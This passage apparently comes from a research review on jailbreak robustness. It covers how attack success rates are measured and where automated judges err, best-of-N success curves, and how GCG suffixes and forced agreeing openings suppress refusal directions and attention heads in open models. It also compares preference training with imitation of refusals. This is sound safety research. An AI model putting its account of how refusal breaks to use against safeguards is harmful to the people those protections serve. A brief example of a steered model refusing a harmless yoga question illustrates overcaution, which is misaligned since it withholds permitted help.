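The expected attack success rate (ASR) is a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR, where a is the true success rate, TPR (true positive rate) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose the true rate is 50% for two models. If the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its safe ones, the expected ASR is 60%. If it flags 76% of the second model's harmful answers and 16% of its safe ones, the expected ASR is 46%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both models.

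The choice of judge also mattered in OpenAI's published comparison of its o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Beyer and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's chart that an automated judge rated o1's responses safe on 87.5% of 313 jailbreak prompts and Claude's on 78.9%. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the answers, the rates were 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.38). Beyer and colleagues also compared two popular judges on more than five million replies from open models and found that their attack success rates differed by up to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

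*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These results understate the judges' overall accuracy, because people labeled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that judges handle well.

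False alarms still matter a lot when an attack makes thousands of attempts, because a single false alarm is enough for the attack to count as a success. On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

### Too few requests, and some that are not harmful

Most public test sets contain between 100 and 500 harmful requests, and Beyer and colleagues found studies that used as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Comparing two models combines the uncertainty of both. In the table above, the 16-point gap between Vicuna and Llama 2 under the language-model judge has a margin of error of about 17 points, if the two samples are treated as independent. The 56-point gap from phrase matching is much larger than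 any such margin, but phrase matching is a worse judge.

Some of the test requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a benchmark of 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. They considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Without any attack, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 31% of the 160 requests and Vicuna-7B answered 52%. Some of that difference may come from Vicuna being more willing to discuss sensitive subjects, which is not a safety failure.

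Beyer and colleagues acknowledge a case for small tests. Strong attacks take so much compute that larger test sets would shut out many academic groups, and a small sample can still reveal a large effect. They also note that machine learning has often progressed despite flawed measurements. These arguments support using small tests to look for promising ideas, but they are weaker grounds for ranking models that score only a few points apart.

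### Whether cheap tests predict expensive ones

If a test that takes little compute could predict the result of one that takes much more, researchers could test many more requests and models. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tried this on 33 fairly small open models. Their larger test combined six attacks, including GCG, PAIR and a collection of handwritten jailbreaks. They tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any prompt produced an answer that two automated judges both considered harmful.

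They compared the results with three tests that use little compute. The first sent the plain request once. The second wrote an agreeing opening into the model's reply and let the model continue. The third altered the numerical representation of the prompt directly, which is much faster than searching for real tokens but produces inputs that no user could type. The full set of attacks took about 29 minutes per request on a high-end processor, the altered representations about five seconds, and the plain request about one second.

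Across six model families, the plain request predicted the full test's ranking of models better than the other two tests did. Its Spearman rank correlation with the full test was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the others. Its Kendall's tau was 0.83, which means that it put about nine out of ten pairs of models in the same order as the full test. It also ranked variants of Llama-3-8B at least as well as the other two tests did, and it was better at ranking versions of that model from different stages of training against attacks.

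Plain requests were much worse at predicting the actual ASR. Among the Llama-3-8B variants, the linear correlation was only 0.62, because several models complied with almost no plain requests but still differed in ASR. The other two tests had higher linear correlations.

These findings qualify the earlier conclusion that plain refusals are a poor guide to robustness. Over a wide range of models, those that comply more often with plain requests also tend to break more often under attack. But this pattern can't reliably rank models that refuse nearly everything, because one or two answers can change their order. Plain requests became the best way to rank models only when at least 50 were used, and Beyer and colleagues expect more robust models to need more. The correlation could also be somewhat too high, because the plain requests and the attacks were tested with the same judges and greedy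 decoding and so may share some errors. Plain requests may also predict the combined result of six attacks well without predicting the result of GCG alone. HarmBench's Koala models complied with far more plain requests than Baichuan 2 but resisted GCG about equally well.

### Success as a curve

Instead of reporting ASR at a single number of tries, researchers can model how it grows as the tries add up. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, fitted a curve to measured success rates and extended it to larger numbers of tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful request has its own chance of success per try and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries N, this gives:

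ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α)

C is a constant, and α describes how quickly the share of requests that have never succeeded falls with more tries. α is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. If 60% of requests have failed on all of their first 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 30% should still have failed after 1,000, so the ASR would rise from 40% to about 70%. With 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

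Curves like these can cross. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. The curves for two models under one attack can cross for the same mathematical reason. Suppose every request has a 1% chance of success per try on model A, while on model B half the requests have a 4% chance and the other half a 0.01% chance. After one try, B looks about twice as vulnerable, with an ASR of 2% against 1%. After 1,000 tries, A's ASR is almost 100% and B's is about 55%.

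Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found that the chance of success varied much more from request to request on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B than on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-3B. In Biroli's model, a wide spread in this chance makes a language model look weaker when the attacker has few tries and safer when there are many. The experiments do not show which of these models is safest, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the attack to give them similar average success rates.

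Biroli also disputes the formula above. In these experiments, α rose with the number of tries, so a forecast with a fixed α would understate the long-run risk. Biroli replaced the Beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely resistant requests. Using results from up to 100 tries, this version predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 tries on two Qwen models to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' version was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

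The results of both approaches depend on which judge is used. Biroli used two judges on the same answers. The first flagged 4.4% as unsafe, and human reviewers agreed with 14% of those flags. The second flagged 0.3%, and reviewers agreed with 79% of those. Both approaches also assume that tries are independent. GCG and PAIR build on earlier tries, so the formulas do not describe them, but comparing models at only one number of tries is still a problem.

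### What a refusal can hide

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, look at the answers a model could have given as well as the one it gave. They define harmful reachability as the total probability of all harmful continuations up to a fixed length:

H(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every harmful continuation y of prompt x

There are too many possible continuations to check them all, so Kapoor and colleagues follow no more than the two most likely tokens at each of eight steps. This gives up to 256 short openings. A language model judges which openings are harmful, and the researchers add up the probabilities of those. The total leaves out harmful continuations that begin any other way.

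They applied this to four open models and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. With greedy decoding and no attack, all four had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. But their harmful reachability varied roughly a hundredfold: 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The order changed when they put the requests into 18 known jailbreak templates and took the highest reachability for each request. The two Qwen models scored about 0.91, Mistral 0.78 and Llama 0.14. Mistral looked by far the worst without an attack, but better than the Qwen models with the templates. Ordinary ASR could not distinguish these three models under attack, because at least one template eventually worked on every request.

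To see whether reachability predicts real answers, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full replies to each of 540 prompts per model and had a different model judge them. The rank correlation between reachability and the share of harmful replies ranged from 0.53 for Llama to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B. The measure is informative, but it cannot replace testing. Eight-token openings are often too short to tell whether an answer will be harmful, and a model that starts to comply may still stop. Qwen2.5-7B judged these openings, although it was one of the models under test.

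### When a difference can be credited to the models

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that ASRs can be compared only if they refer to quantities worth comparing and the test measures them accurately. Two open-weight models should therefore get the same clearly harmful requests, and enough of them that the difference exceeds the margin of error. The number of answers and the sampling method should also match, and the test should include several budgets to show whether the models' ranking depends on the number of tries. The rate without an attack should be measured with the same number of tries as the rate with one, or the effect of the extra tries will look like an effect of the attack.

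The search also has to suit both models equally well. Researchers can check the opening and the formatting for each model, test whether a longer search changes the result, and include a different kind of attack. People should then check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each model and attack, because an overall accuracy figure can hide a bias toward one of them.

None of the comparisons so far meets all these conditions, but the one between Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat comes fairly close. Llama-2-Chat resisted GCG better under all three of Nguyen and colleagues' judges and in Zou and colleagues' exact-match test, which needs no judge. The usual opening suits both models, and Llama-2-Chat also resisted most of HarmBench's other attacks, so a software error in GCG is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The direction of the difference very probably comes from the models themselves,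 but its size depends heavily on the test. The evidence that GPT-OSS-20B resists GCG is weaker because it comes from one small search with one automated judge. The negative gaps in the MLCommons benchmark are also uncertain because the benchmark's judge made many errors, possibly more on some models than on others.

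## What an adversarial suffix does inside the model

Attack success rates show how often a suffix works, but not how. With an open-weight model, researchers can record the numbers the model computes before it answers and see which internal signals correlate with refusal. To test whether a signal causes refusal, they have to change it during the computation and see whether the answer changes.

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. The list has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a chat model, a few fixed template tokens follow the user's message to mark where the reply begins. The model predicts the start of its reply from the activations at the last of these tokens, so information about the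 request must reach that token to influence how the reply opens.

### How researchers estimate a refusal direction

Researchers run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

They can then score any prompt by its projection, which measures how far its activations, a, lie along r:

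projection = (a · r) / |r|

If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (7, 2) for harmful prompts and (3, 2) for harmless ones, r would be their difference, (4, 0). A prompt with activations (6, 5) would have a projection of 6 onto r, and the 5 would not affect it.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 128 prompts of each kind. They calculated a candidate direction for each layer and template token, then kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate prompts. Erasing this direction from a model's activations made the model refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests. Adding it while the model processed harmless requests made the model refuse those too, as when one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga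 could be dangerous.

These interventions show that the direction affects refusal, but they don't show what it represents. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than whether the model refuses them, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger instead.

Having such a direction also doesn't make a model robust. Arditi and colleagues found one in every model they tested, including Llama 2 Chat and Qwen Chat, which differed greatly in how well they resisted GCG in HarmBench.

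### One direction or several

Other directions may control refusal too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for them in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions generally controlled refusal. A cone here is the set of all mixtures of a few perpendicular directions in non-negative amounts. Directions sampled from cones with more dimensions were less reliable, especially in small models. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because their longer lists of activations leave room for more distinct directions.

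Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one direction, another that was perpendicular to it also weakened in later layers, because the layers in between mix signals. They therefore looked for directions that kept their strength when the others were erased, and found several. In a small Gemma model, erasing more of these at once reduced refusal further, which suggests that each contributes separately. They also showed that suffixes, which only add text to the prompt, can suppress one of these directions.

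The projection on a single direction is therefore a useful but incomplete measure of refusal. A suffix might leave the projection fairly high and still get a harmful answer by weakening something else that refusal depends on. A model with more independent refusal directions might also be harder to attack, but these experiments did not compare the models' robustness.

### From the suffix to an agreeing reply

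Arditi and colleagues also studied how one adversarial suffix affects activations in a small model, Qwen-1.8B-Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. Activations at the last token matched the refusal direction closely for the unchanged requests and for those with random strings. With the adversarial suffix, the match fell to about the level of harmless requests.

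The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction drew mainly on the request when a random string followed it. When the adversarial suffix followed it instead, these heads drew more on the suffix and less on the request, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply.

This suggests that heads that would normally pass on information about the harmful request pass on information about the suffix instead, which lowers the projection on the refusal direction and makes the model more likely to open its reply with agreement. But Arditi and colleagues only observed the shift in attention, for one suffix on one model, so they could not tell whether it caused the attack to succeed.

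In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif generated 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B and combined them with 741 harmful requests, for nearly 900,000 prompts. In 1,000 of the successful attacks, they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to different parts of the text. The attacks almost always failed when they blocked the path to the template tokens, but only occasionally when they blocked other paths.

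They also tested the reverse by copying the attention output at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. Across 300 such pairs, most of the failed attacks then succeeded. On this model, GCG therefore seems to depend on the path from the suffix to the template tokens, and what passes along that path is usually enough to produce a harmful answer.

The suffix does more than make the model begin its reply by agreeing. When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote that opening into the reply themselves, blocking the same path still made more than 60% of the attacks fail for most suffixes.

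To measure the influence of each part of the prompt, they used a dominance score:

dominance of a part = (y_part · y) / |y|²

Here y is the total attention output at the last template token, and y_part is the portion from one part of the prompt. The scores for all tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, while the request's contribution was heavily suppressed.

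Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was a moderate 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest. This doesn't show that dominance makes a suffix work on more requests, but the pattern also appeared among attacks that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful attacks.

If attacks depend on this flow of information, weakening it should protect the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues reduced by 90% the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens. The ASR of the prompts they tested fell from about 60% to 9% for Gemma2-2B, 16% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on tests of knowledge and helpfulness fell by about two points or less. As with the perplexity filter tested on Vicuna, a search that took this defense into account might succeed more often.

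The attention shift may also be specific to text placed at the end of a prompt. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports that the link between attention and attack success depends on where the added tokens are.

### Harm signals and refusal signals

A suffix could work by hiding from the model the fact that a request is harmful, or by stopping that information from leading to a refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. This makes each feature easier to interpret than the original activations.

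Yeo and colleagues looked for features that influence refusal in seven categories of harm. They treated the features common to all seven as refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and those specific to some categories as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing much larger random sets of features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. This suggests that harm features help trigger refusal features.

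They then studied harmful requests reworded to look harmless. The table shows how much less active each type of feature was on these requests than on openly harmful versions of them.

| Features | Outcome of the disguised request | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful answer | 73% | 40% |
| Refusal | No harmful answer | 18% | 10% |
| Harm | Harmful answer | 49% | 10% |
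| Harm | No harmful answer | 30% | 5% |

In both Llama and Gemma, refusal features weakened much more when the attack succeeded than when it failed. Harm features barely changed in Llama, which suggests that the model still represented the request as harmful but did not refuse it. In Gemma, harm features weakened too. These are correlations, since the researchers compared different prompts and did not change the features directly.

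Their evidence on suffixes is less relevant to GCG because they could not get GCG to work on either model and instead used readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire. These suffixes reduced refusal-feature activity by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. Ben-Tov and colleagues found many working GCG suffixes on the same Gemma model, so GCG's failure probably had more to do with the search than with the model.

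In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) included GCG along with PAIR and other attacks. From about 10,000 attempts, they kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version, which left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B. In each model, about 20 attention heads, mostly in early layers, contributed less to refusal under attack, while a similar number, mostly in middle layers, contributed more.

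When the researchers suppressed the early heads on plain harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from about zero to 99.5% on Llama-3-8B and 83.7% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suppressing the same number of random heads gave rates of 4% and 10%. So losing the early heads' contribution is enough to break refusal, although real attacks may also work in other ways. The middle-layer heads help explain why signs of harm remain after a successful attack. When Yin and colleagues suppressed them, average activation strength in the later layers they measured fell by only 14% to 18%, so other components probably help maintain the signal.

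Harm and refusal signals also seem to be separate in other models. *HARC* (2026) estimated a direction for each signal and found that the two diverge at certain layers, with a similar structure across five model families.

### Why models may differ

A suffix could fail because the request activates refusal too strongly to begin with, or because the suffix has too little effect. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured both. They call the plain request's projection its refusal connectivity and the amount by which a suffix lowers it the suffix push. By definition:

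projection with suffix = refusal connectivity − suffix push

In a toy example with invented numbers, two models refuse whenever the projection is above 3, and a suffix lowers the projection by 4 in both.

| Toy model | Plain request | Change from suffix | With suffix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −4 | 4 | Refuses |
| B | 5 | −4 | 1 | Complies |

Both models refuse the plain request, so a test without an attack would not distinguish them. Model A's projection starts further from the threshold. If the suffix lowered model B's projection by only 1, B would refuse too. Real models have no such sharp threshold, and their projections are on different scales, so raw values can't be compared between models.

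Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models and tested them on requests other than the ones they were optimized for, giving 990,000 combinations of request and suffix per model. A larger push was associated with a higher chance of success on all four models. With the other factors at their average values, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 37 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 32 on Vicuna-13B, 21 on Qwen2.5-3B and 3 on Llama-3.2-1B.

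Attacks were less likely to succeed on requests with higher refusal connectivity on every model except Llama-3.2-1B, where the effect was not statistically significant. When the researchers analyzed connectivity alone, it was significant only for Vicuna. This is probably because a request with a higher projection can also drop further, so its advantage is visible only when comparing requests pushed by the same amount. Shifts in other directions had less effect, and whether they helped or hindered the attack depended on the model.

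These results are correlations. In a more direct test, Ball and colleagues reworded requests and found that versions with a higher projection tended to be harder to attack, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama-3.2-1B). Rewording a request can change other things besides its projection.

The analysis also compares requests and suffixes within each model, so it doesn't show that requests starting further from the threshold are why Llama-2-Chat resists GCG better than Vicuna. Vicuna's requests did have the widest spread of refusal connectivity, which the researchers suggest may be why Vicuna answers some harmful requests even without a suffix. The measured factors accounted for about 69% of the variation in success on Qwen but only 19% on Llama-3.2-1B, the model on which suffixes transferred least between requests, so other factors must matter a great deal there.

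Some models may resist attacks better partly because they more reliably turn signs of harm into refusals. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads a model's activations, and compared how well the detector and the model's own refusals identify harmful prompts. They scored both from 0 to 1 on ten datasets, some of which contain jailbreaks. On Gemma-2B, refusals scored 0.47 and the detector 0.85. On Llama-3-8B, they scored 0.80 and 0.89. Across the seven models tested, refusal scores varied more than twice as widely as detector scores. The models may therefore differ less in whether they represent harm than in whether they refuse in response. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers used labeled examples to choose which activations the detector reads, and a model may have good reason to answer some prompts that a dataset labels harmful.

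The location of the relevant heads also varies between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) studied a direction shared by refusals of harmful requests and refusals due to missing knowledge. The heads that contributed most to this direction were concentrated in late layers in a Llama and a Qwen model, but spread over early and middle layers in a Gemma model. A suffix that disrupts a few heads might do less damage when many others contribute, but the paper does not link the location of these heads to robustness.

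### Whether safety tuning reaches past the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues argue that safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. Their test with base models, described earlier, showed that a refusing opening makes the rest of an answer much safer even without safety tuning. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token)

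Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.45 to 0.0009. But if an attack gets the model to produce the first token, the rest still has a probability of 0.9, the same as before training.

Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful answers, one token at a time, to see where training had changed the models' predictions. The two versions differed most at the first few tokens and much less later on. This is a correlation, but the researchers also ran an intervention. When they started Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful output in 42% of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57%.

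Ordinary training may give models little reason to learn anything deeper than opening with a refusal. People who write example answers don't normally begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward depends on replies the model itself produces, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that training could correct.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so training on those later tokens changes little. They prove that if the next token has a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the model's predictions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. With a probability of 0.99, the limit is about 0.14C. But in the two Llama base models they measured, later tokens had probabilities of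 only about 0.5, which raises the limit to C, too loose to be useful. The measurements do show that later tokens become easier to predict, so the explanation is plausible, but the proof does not establish it for real models.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied why forcing a model to begin its reply with agreement makes it answer harmful requests, mainly using models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the forced opening reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The requests the model answered had produced just as strong a harm signal as those it refused without the forced opening. The opening comes after the request, so it cannot change what the model has already computed for the request. When Kwon added the harm signal back during the first half of the reply, the model refused 42% of the requests. When the signal was added during the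 second half, at twice the strength, the model refused only 6%.

Kwon also tested a base model with no safety tuning. Blocking the early part of the reply from attending to the forced opening reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%. The opening therefore seems to work mainly because language models continue text consistently, not because it switches off a safety mechanism.

It is less clear what happens to the harm signal once the reply is under way. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) trained a classifier on activations from before the reply and found that it had difficulty separating harmful from safe requests after a forced opening. This could mean that the signal faded, or that the model represents the same information differently once the reply begins. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal became clearer deeper into a harmful reply, but only in the activations of template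 tokens that the researchers inserted. The signal was much less clear in the activations of the reply's own tokens.

The strongest evidence that depth matters comes from changing how a model is trained. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 safety examples, many of which begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's helpfulness.

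| Test of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ASR with five harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| ASR under GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| ASR under GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Win rate on a helpfulness test | 51.8% | 49.5% |

Some of the improvement may come from the extra safety training itself rather than its depth. But the effect was much larger on forced openings, as one would expect if the model had learned to recover from a bad start. Training without this kind of data can also produce deeper changes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100.

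GCG still succeeded almost a fifth of the time on the deepened model, so shallow alignment can't be its only weakness. The blocking experiments by Ben-Tov and colleagues support this, since suffixes still mattered after the reply had begun with agreement. Lyu and colleagues report that a reply can turn harmful even after a long refusal, so protecting only the beginning is not enough. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the evidence fits shallow alignment in some models but does not show that safety is merely a filter added on top.

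Shallow alignment also does little to explain why some models resist GCG better than others. Llama-2-7B-Chat is one of the more resistant models in the comparisons with Vicuna and in HarmBench, but it is also one of the two models in which Qi and colleagues found shallow alignment.

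## Preference training compared with imitation of refusals

Llama-2-Chat went through preference optimization and Vicuna did not, so this training is an obvious candidate to explain the difference between them. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) looked for the same pattern in a wider group of models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. Models trained for safety with RLHF or DPO mostly resisted GCG, even when the attack was optimized directly on them. GCG quickly broke models that had learned to refuse by imitating examples, including some that almost never answered plain harmful requests.

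### Thirteen models under GCG

Six of the 13 open models had gone through RLHF or DPO for safety: two sizes each of Llama-2-Chat and Google's Gemma, and two versions of a chat model called Starling. The other seven had not: two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, plus Koala, MPT and OpenChat. In each setting, Meade and colleagues ran GCG three times, each time searching for a single suffix that would work on 25 AdvBench requests. They used Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the replies. The results are increases in ASR, with decreases counted as zero.

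Suffixes found on Vicuna and Guanaco did not, on average, raise the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B or the newer Starling. Searching directly on a preference-trained model often failed too. The three suffixes found this way on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its ASR by an average of 4 points, and two of them produced no harmful answers. Suffixes found on one size of Llama-2-Chat did not work reliably on the other. Ball and colleagues later described transfer between models as well established, so its absence here may be specific to these models.

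### A copy of Llama 2 that lacked its robustness

To study imitation more closely, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on three sets of examples. The first contained ordinary single-turn conversations, with Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers in place of the original ones. The second, called Saferpaca, combined 20,000 general instructions with 2,000 safety examples. The third, SelfAlign, contained answers that a base model had generated by following a few human-written guidelines.

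The table shows how often these and other models answered plain harmful requests, averaged over five test sets.

| Model | How it learned to refuse | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | RLHF | 0.00% |
| Copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Imitation of its answers | 0.20% |
| Starling-7B (newer version) | Preference training | 1.02% |
| Saferpaca | Imitation of safety examples | 2.10% |
| SelfAlign | Imitation of self-generated answers | 4.81% |
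| Vicuna-7B | Imitation of a larger model | 12.02% |
| Koala-7B | Imitation of larger models | 20.41% |

The copy's 0.20% comes from one harmful answer to the 100 requests in one of the sets. By this measure, it was as safe as the model it had imitated and safer than Starling. But under GCG, the ASRs of the copy, Saferpaca, SelfAlign and Vicuna all rose sharply within the first few steps of the search. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling took much longer to attack, and their ASRs rose less on average than that of any imitation model.

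The suffixes that broke imitation models also worked on requests not used in the search, including some about hate speech and other subjects far from the original 25. Meade and colleagues plotted this result for four imitation models, and on all four the ASR rose more on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the ones used in the search.

The copy is the most useful case because it had so much in common with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The two models had the same size and pretraining, and Meade and colleagues trained the copy with the same chat template and system prompt. The copy also learned its refusals from Llama-2-7B-Chat's wording. These similarities can't easily explain why it was so much less robust.

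The model trained to imitate Llama-2-Chat lacked more than preference optimization. It went through its training data only once, and ordinary conversations probably include few harmful requests. Meta had used far more safety data and had also trained Llama-2-Chat to respond as if it had been given a safety prompt. The experiment shows that a model can learn another's refusals without becoming as robust, but it doesn't show which part of the original training provided that robustness.

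Saferpaca and SelfAlign are weaker evidence because their examples did not come from Llama-2-Chat, but they show that the problem isn't specific to one teacher model. A fourth model, fine-tuned on the small general-purpose LIMA dataset, gave harmful answers to 63% of the plain requests, so Meade and colleagues left it out of the attack comparison. Some safety examples seem necessary even for refusing plain requests, but 2,000 were not enough to make those refusals hold under GCG.

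### How robust the preference-trained models were

Meade and colleagues repeated part of Zou and colleagues' original experiment, using phrase matching to judge success. On the 25 requests used in the search, the ASR for Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 50% over three suffixes, and the best suffix reached 84.6%. For Vicuna-7B, the average was 88.5% and the best 96.2%. The gap between the models is large on average but fairly small for the best suffixes, which are what an attacker would use.

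Finding one suffix that works across many requests is also harder than finding a separate suffix for each, and Beyer and colleagues broke Llama-2-7B-Chat on most requests by searching separately. Meade and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their searches ran out of time before converging. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) similarly reports that GCG needed more effort on models after fine-tuning. Llama-2-Chat is therefore better described as hard to attack than as immune.

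Starling's robustness is particularly uncertain. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues found that a Starling model carried out 65% of self-contained requests when asked plainly and 89% under GCG. OpenChat, which has no preference training for safety, carried out slightly fewer, at 50.5% and 85.5%. Both models seemed much safer in the study by Meade and colleagues, where suffixes often failed to transfer to OpenChat, unlike the other models without preference training.

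The system prompt could explain much of this. Meade and colleagues ran Starling and OpenChat with Llama 2's system prompt, which includes an instruction not to give harmful answers. Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala were only prompted to be helpful and polite. The two studies also used different requests and judges, so the prompt may not be the only reason. But if it does explain Starling's result, the evidence for preference training comes only from Llama 2 and Gemma, which come from two developers. Gemma had no system prompt in these tests, so its resistance to transferred suffixes cannot have come from one.

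### Preference training that did not help

Zephyr-7B is often used as a counterexample. Tunstall and colleagues trained it with DPO in 2023, but they used comparisons of helpfulness and did not aim to make it safe. In HarmBench, Zephyr carried out 83% of the self-contained requests when asked plainly and 90.5% under GCG. Mazeika and colleagues made the same base model highly resistant to GCG by training it against the attack, so Zephyr's weakness does not come from the pretrained model.

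Zephyr shows that preference optimization does not produce refusals by itself, so the preference comparisons have to include harmful requests and favor refusing them. Zephyr is weaker evidence about robustness, since it already answers 83% of harmful requests and has few refusals for GCG to undo.

Baichuan 2 is a better test of preference training because its reinforcement learning covered harmlessness. It refused most plain requests, but GCG usually succeeded against it, so even preference training that covers safety isn't always enough to stop the attack. "Preference-trained" can also refer to very different procedures. Xu and colleagues list online reinforcement learning as the alignment method for Qwen2.5-7B, but supervised fine-tuning and DPO for Llama-3-8B. The amount and content of the training may matter more than whether it is classed as preference training.

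### How Meta trained Llama-2-Chat

Meta's training procedure for Llama 2 was unusually extensive for an open model in 2023. In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning followed by several rounds of RLHF, which produced five successive versions. People compared pairs of answers from recent versions, and Meta used these comparisons to update its reward models before the next round, so the reward models were trained on the kinds of answers the current model was giving.

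There were two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single score would have had to balance the two. Meta combined them with a simple rule:

reward = safety score, if the prompt was a safety prompt or the safety score was below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Suppose an answer to an ordinary prompt scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. Its reward is 0.1, whereas averaging the two scores would give 0.5. Under this rule, helpfulness cannot offset a clearly unsafe rating from the safety model.

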